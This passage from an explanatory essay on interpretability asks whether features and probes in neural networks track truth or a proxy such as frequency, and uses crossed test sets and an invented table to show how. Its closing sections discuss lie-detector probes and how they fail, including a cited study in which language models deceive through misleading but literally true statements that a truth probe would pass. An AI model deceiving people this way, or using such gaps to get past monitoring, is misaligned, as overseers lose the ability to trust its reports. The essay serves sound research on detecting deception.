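The new network classified about 63% of the ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. It could only have learned this from the tiny changes, so the patterns that fooled the first network must also help identify real cats and dogs. Because networks of different designs learn many of the same patterns, a picture altered to fool one often fools others too.

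If features in three networks are active on photographs of cats, they may all be responding to a faint pattern that usually accompanies cats. Adding the pattern to a picture of a dog would test this. In 2023, Ang Li and colleagues reported that such patterns are much less useful to networks that learn without labels, for instance by filling in hidden parts of a picture. Comparing networks trained with different objectives could therefore reveal a proxy that comparing networks with different designs would not.

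### Crossing the referent with the proxy

Devbunova's test with four kinds of prompt works for any feature with a suspected proxy. The researcher collects inputs that have both the supposed referent and the proxy, only the referent, only the proxy, or neither, and compares how often the feature is active on each group.

Suppose the three truth features are active on these shares of statements, where "common" means often asserted. The last column shows how often a feature that tracked truth might be active.

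| Statements | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Tracks truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and common | 95% | 96% | 93% | 95% |
| True and rare | 12% | 10% | 14% | 88% |
| False and common | 90% | 91% | 89% | 10% |
| False and rare | 8% | 7% | 9% | 6% |

The three networks never differ by more than four percentage points, yet all three features track frequency. For network 1, the average effect of each property is

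truth: [(95 − 90) + (12 − 8)] / 2 = 4.5 points

frequency: [(95 − 12) + (90 − 8)] / 2 = 82.5 points

Correlations among the features would not have revealed this, because a proxy that affects them all makes them correlate just as any other common cause would. An ordinary test set would not have revealed it either. If 90% of true statements and 10% of false ones are common, the first feature is active on 87% of the true statements and 16% of the false ones, so it classifies about 85% of statements correctly. Its accuracy is only 52% when the four groups are the same size.

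The remaining effect of 4.5 points may not be due to truth. With 100 statements in each group, chance alone would typically change it by about 2.8 points. And if the true statements in the common group are slightly more common than the false ones, a feature that tracks only frequency will show a small effect of truth.

The researcher should report all four rates, not only the averages. A feature for "true and common" might be active on 95% of the first group and 8% of each of the others. One for "true or common" might be active on 95% of each of the first three groups and 8% of the last. Truth and frequency have the same average effect in both cases, 43.5 points, so the researcher needs the four rates to tell which combination the feature follows. Comparing them is a practical way to deal with the disjunction problem, at least for combinations of the two properties in the table.

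To put statements into the right groups, the researcher has to measure how common they are. Haller and colleagues could do something similar for the model OLMo because its training text is public. They counted how often sequences of words from their statements appeared in that text, and found that the counts were closely related to the model's perplexity. Perplexity is easier to measure, but it is a risky substitute here because a model that uses truth to predict text will predict true statements better, giving them lower perplexity. Matching true and false statements for perplexity may therefore also remove some of the effect of truth.

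Crossing is most useful after a search for matching features has produced candidates. Ognev and colleagues had to discard most of their candidates because the latents tracked a topic that usually accompanied the concept. A crossed test set could identify many such latents automatically.

### What a crossed test set can miss

Like any decorrelated test set, a crossed one covers only the proxies someone has thought of, which is how a probe could pass three tests on Gemma 4 and then fail on characters. Each added yes-or-no proxy doubles the number of groups of statements needed, so crossing truth with five proxies takes 64 groups. Some of those groups will be hard to fill, such as false statements that are rare, formally phrased, long, socially acceptable and typical of textbooks.

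Another approach is to compare the feature's behaviour on several unrelated kinds of text and look for unexpected results. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) used statements that people believed in a particular historical period. It notes that its truth probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. But it also found that the direction separating statements people believed at the time from those they thought false was nearly perpendicular to its truth direction. So the truth probe had not found acceptance in a given period, which was one suspected proxy.

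Some proxies can't be separated from the referent at all. Every triangle with three equal sides also has three equal angles, so no triangle can show which of the two properties a feature tracks. Truth is similarly hard to separate from what the person labelling the statements believes. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a probe learns to predict the labels, which match the truth only if they are all correct. The labeller can't knowingly separate the two by including a true statement that they believe is false.

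Researchers can reduce this problem by using statements they can label without relying on opinion. For example, they can use a calculator to label long sums that nobody has worked out before, or label predictions about an election once the result is known. However, such statements may not resemble the ones that matter most, such as a model's claims about its own reasons.

Unusual inputs can also change how a feature behaves. In the invented table, the features are active on only about 12% of the rare truths. They may track frequency, or they may track truth but be inactive because the networks never learned that those statements are true. So the researcher has to check that each network can correctly answer questions about the rare statements. Von Klinski and colleagues did something similar when they asked the normal assistant each question five times and discarded the questions it got wrong.

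A check that the model can answer the questions has to use the same wording as the probe test. Haller and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with only the questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly, and the probes' performance still declined about as steeply as perplexity rose. But the model had answered the original questions, and it may have had trouble understanding the altered ones. If typos prevented it from working out whether a statement was true, the probes could do worse even if its truth feature doesn't track familiar spelling.

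The feature may also move to a different part of the text. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) found that probes trained on statements or short conversations did very poorly on longer conversations unless the lie came at the very end. The results improved considerably when a fixed closing sentence asked the model to think about truth and lies in the conversation. So a probe that fails on an unusual input might be tracking a proxy, or the researcher might be reading the activations in the wrong place.

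### When the proxy may as well be the referent

One might reply that the only mistake in these cases is the researcher's label. If a feature is active on common statements, true or false, then it refers to common statements. Ilyas and colleagues take this view of fragile patterns. Training a network only to name objects correctly does not favor patterns that people can see, so a response to a faint pattern is not an error by the standard the network was trained on.

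The reply is often right about the feature, but accepting it means accepting that the feature doesn't track what the researcher said it did. The reply also requires some way to choose among properties that occur together. Yetman's map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and about the kind of ink available at the factory. It represents the streets and not the ink, because what its user does with it depends on where the streets are and not on the ink. Similarly, a feature that helped a model repeat popular claims, but not check arithmetic, would represent popularity and not truth.

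Whether the difference matters depends on how someone uses the feature. A frequency feature that is right 85% of the time may be good enough for sorting ordinary encyclopaedia sentences, as long as they resemble those in the test set. It would be a poor test of new scientific claims, because new claims are rare whether they are true or false. It would also be worst at detecting the false claims that people repeat most.

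The difference matters even more for a lie detector, because a model may lie when the false answer is the likely one or the one that follows its instructions. Jayabahu's probe, trained on conversations with allies, would have classified nearly every lie to a rival as true. A test detector that tracks benchmark layout would raise false alarms whenever a student pasted in a multiple-choice question, and would miss a safety test written as a casual conversation.

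Even a perfect truth probe could be tracking a proxy if its user wanted to detect deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open-source language models and found that some could reliably deceive by making misleading but not false statements. Suppose a buyer asks whether a car has been in an accident, and the seller, knowing it has, replies that a mechanic found no faults last week. If the mechanic found none, a truth probe should classify the reply as true, though it is deceptive. A researcher who wants to detect deception therefore has to vary deception and falsehood independently, using misleading truths and honest mistakes as well as ordinary lies.
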